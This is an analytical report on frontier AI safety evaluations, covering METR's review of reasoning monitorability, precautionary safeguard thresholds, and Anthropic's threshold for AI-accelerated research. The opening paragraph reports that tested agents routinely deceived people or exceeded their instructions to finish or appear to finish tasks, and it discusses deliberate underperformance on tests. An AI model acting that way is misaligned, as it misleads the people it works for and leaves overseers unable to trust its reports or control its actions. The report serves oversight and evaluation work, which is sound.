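That check works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. In its spring 2026 review of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that the models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. METR based this on how the models are built, their scores on four benchmarks when they couldn't reason in writing, and the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. On this evidence, deliberate underperformance looks like a smaller source of error so far than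 saturation. But METR also found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to finish it, so evaluators can't assume that a model is acting in good faith.

### Acting when a test can't rule the danger out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards that its policy calls AI Safety Level 3, applying its rule that a model counts as over a threshold unless the company can show otherwise. OpenAI made a similar decision that summer for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 because it couldn't rule out that they would help someone create a biological weapon. Google DeepMind also took extra precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the companies could not prove or rule out that their models posed these risks.

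Let p be the chance that the model is over the threshold, L the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and c the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth having when p × L is greater than c. If they would prevent a thousand times more harm than they cost, a chance of just over 0.1 percent is enough. Nobody knows p or L accurately, but for weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, safeguards are worth having even if the estimates of both are far off. Wrongly adding safeguards is also easier to undo than wrongly leaving them out, because a company can switch off an unnecessary filter but can't recover stolen weights.

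In October 2024, Anthropic outlined plans for safeguards that included automatic filters on prompts and answers, further monitoring after the fact, a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the filters, and a rule that more than one person must approve access to the weights. These measures take staff and computing power, and filters sometimes block legitimate work. Anthropic also planned a vetting process so that it could adjust the safeguards for trusted partners who needed it, which suggests that it expected the standard version to hinder some users.

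Benchmarks can also make models look more useful than they are. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's time-horizon chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal use. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Passing a test still shows that a model can do at least what was tested. But building a weapon is messy practical work, and a model that does very well on written questions may help less with the rest of that work than its score suggests.

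For biological weapons, precaution still seems right. The safeguards cover a narrow range of topics that most users never ask about, and the possible harm is enormous. Precaution is harder to justify when crossing a threshold triggers an expensive response, such as halting a training run. As tests saturate, "we can't rule it out" becomes true of nearly every new model, and a company that must take expensive action each time has a strong incentive to decide that it can rule out the danger, or to rewrite the rule.

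In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to describe the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and what it had done about them. But Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

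## Has a threshold been crossed before an assessment caught it?

The best-documented case involves Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In early February 2026, the threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and Anthropic struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it. Two weeks later, the company replaced the threshold as part of the rewrite that introduced Risk Reports.

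Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the new threshold is met if the company determines either that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five, or that it has observed or expects a "dramatic acceleration", defined as a doubling in the pace of progress. The pace must be twice both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automated research, rather than more staff or computation, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

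Replacing every researcher is a much higher bar than automating entry-level work, so even if it was hard to show that a model fell below the old threshold, it could be easy to show that it fell below the first half of the new one, though the second half was what mattered in 2026.

Doubling progress is also much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic changed the wording in April because readers could have confused the two. In the company's example, a doubled pace means 81-fold growth a year. If training computation still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient that year. They normally become three times as efficient each year, so this would be three years of algorithmic progress in one.

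Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to achieve this. Cotra assumed that researchers' labour and the computation used for experiments matter about equally. If labour is multiplied by L and computation for experiments stays on its old path, algorithmic progress speeds up by the square root of L, so tripling its speed takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times as fast at the start, and perhaps ten times by now, because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

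### The February and August reports

In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied heavily on an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR reviewed the report in May and found that the argument did not adequately support the conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

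METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed from the evidence in the original report alone, but by May it had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a whole field of research. That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it arrived after the release, so it would have been little use as a warning. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it, which is what Anthropic was dealing with by the summer.

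Anthropic's August report covered models up to July 15. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis for security specialists, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated. The pace of progress therefore became more important evidence. Anthropic said publicly that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI was a key reason the faster trend continued.

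METR also saw a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

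METR seems right about this. A reader of the public report could reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be above the threshold. Anthropic's statement accurately described its central estimate, and it had a reason to favor a lower figure. But the chance of exceeding a safety threshold matters at least as much as the best guess.

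The burden of proof had also changed. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, a model counted as over a threshold unless the company could show that it was far enough below. If Anthropic had applied that rule to the pace of research, the sentence in its private report would probably have triggered the stronger safeguards. Under the current policy, the threshold counts as met only if the company determines that it has been met, and the policy doesn't specify how likely a doubling has to be.

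### METR's measurement of the speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at this question so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent just over eleven weeks inside Anthropic, finishing on October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models.

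The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast index scores rose before and after October 2025. Based on this comparison and on evidence that isn't public, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
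|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the second row gives a better sense of how much is unknown. METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

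The 1.9 figure also depends heavily on the baseline. METR's runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in that period. If the true baseline were 10 percent higher, 1.9 would fall to about 1.7. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress was understated, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

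METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of that acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff's estimates of the gain in their own work averaged about twelve times. This is close to Cotra's figure of ten, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's figure depends on simple assumptions about how research works.

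Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to determine.

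Anthropic has a serious reason for withholding the details. If they would speed up its competitors, publishing them could cause the acceleration that the threshold is meant to warn about. But withholding them leaves the public relying on METR's word. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These disclosures make METR easier to trust, but outsiders can't use them to check the estimate.

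### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

It is still unclear whether the threshold had been crossed by July 15. METR considered a crossing plausible, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't happened by then. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the number was above or below two, and the private figure of 1.97 is so close to two that a small change in method would push it over.

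The case is stronger for the autumn. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra argues that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably most of the reason. The claim about AI's role fits the policy well, because the policy only requires that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and 80 percent would surely count. The claim that progress doubled is weaker, because the policy compares the current pace with the *fastest* extended progress before AI helped much. If METR's baseline was a slow stretch, doubling that pace isn't enough.

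On November 2, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it filed a new version of the listing document, saying it had met the threshold based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that the system card and the new filing are compatible, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

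An expected doubling is much harder for outsiders to check than an observed one. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts were among the material it had redacted from METR's assessment. Still, acting on a forecast is sensible here, because waiting for the doubling to show up in benchmark scores means acting late.

### How late the warning came

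For example, after three months at the doubled pace, a model is three months ahead of the old trend. If its score could be off by the equivalent of three months' ordinary progress, the company still can't tell whether the pace has doubled or the model scored high by chance. By then effective compute has grown threefold, and the company needs more models and more time to be sure.

In the first version of its filing, on October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. Zinner compared the versions and found that a week later the company added that this had already happened. Anthropic's research can therefore speed up significantly without the company noticing at the time. Anthropic didn't give a date or size for the acceleration, so the admission doesn't establish that it missed a threshold crossing.

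Outsiders are further behind because they mostly see released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Including the unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend, and it raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A developer that had used his forecast to set its safety margin would have made the margin far too small.

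Whether Anthropic was late by its own rules depends on the word "expect". In August it had a central estimate just below two and thought its models were a key reason why progress remained fast. If it already expected a full doubling soon, it should have declared the threshold met then, almost three months before it did, but it had no such duty if it expected the pace to level off. Its private forecasts might show which it expected, but the public can't see them. The November 2 filing is ambiguous in the same way, because it is hard to see much difference between saying that a doubling may be imminent and expecting one.

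Outside scrutiny could have come later than it did, because METR's review came out of its separate project on acceleration. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the company's board, can request an external review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust hadn't done so for the August report and thought it should next time.

### Whether danger followed

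No catastrophe followed, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. As METR understood it, AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So even if Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, its models still needed people to do much of the important work. METR called this an early-warning threshold, which is supposed to come before the danger.

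An earlier declaration might not have changed much inside the company either. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive logs of critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious research into protecting itself from the world's best-resourced attackers, but it had already launched those projects by April. The policy also describes a much stricter standard, which would require a developer to make a strong argument that even a leading state couldn't steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends that standard to the whole industry but says it can't commit to following it alone.

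On November 30, twenty days after the declaration, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This went much further than the policy required. But pausing general release doesn't by itself stop a company from using its newest models to build the next ones, which is where the danger from automated research begins.

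The lack of harm so far is weak evidence that the margin was wide enough. The main worry is that faster research produces better models, which speed up research again, so the consequences of a missed acceleration may come several model generations later. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding back Anthropic's progress.

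Safeguards can fail even when a developer responds to a possible crossing in time. Anthropic had put filters in place against help with chemical and biological weapons because it couldn't rule out that its models were over the threshold. Its August report also disclosed a gap in those filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and Anthropic revised its past assessment of the weapons risk for the worse.

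### Claude Mythos Preview, a jump that testing caught

In April 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than its earlier models. It held back general release and gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

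A jump of seven months is longer than the six-month forecasts that METR has used to judge whether a model might soon become dangerous. Someone who extrapolated the trend to conclude that this level of hacking was six months away would have been wrong. General capability rose by a similar amount. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that more than eight months' worth of ordinary progress happened in two months. At ninefold growth a year, eight months of progress is a factor of 4.3, so one such jump would use up most of the sixfold margin in Anthropic's original policy. If a six-month assessment interval contained one such jump and four ordinary months, the total growth would be ninefold.

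Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people responsible confirmed to the company in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from AI, though Anthropic said this was the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public. If the attribution is right, the jump wouldn't have counted towards the threshold for automated research, however large it was. But a model outgrows a safety margin as quickly when people make the discoveries as when AI does.

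Testing worked here partly because ordinary criminals could misuse the model only after its release. Automated research has no such delay, because the company is the user and the speed-up begins as soon as its staff start working with the model. Anthropic also held the model back by choice, since its policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Another developer with the same policy and test results could have released it.
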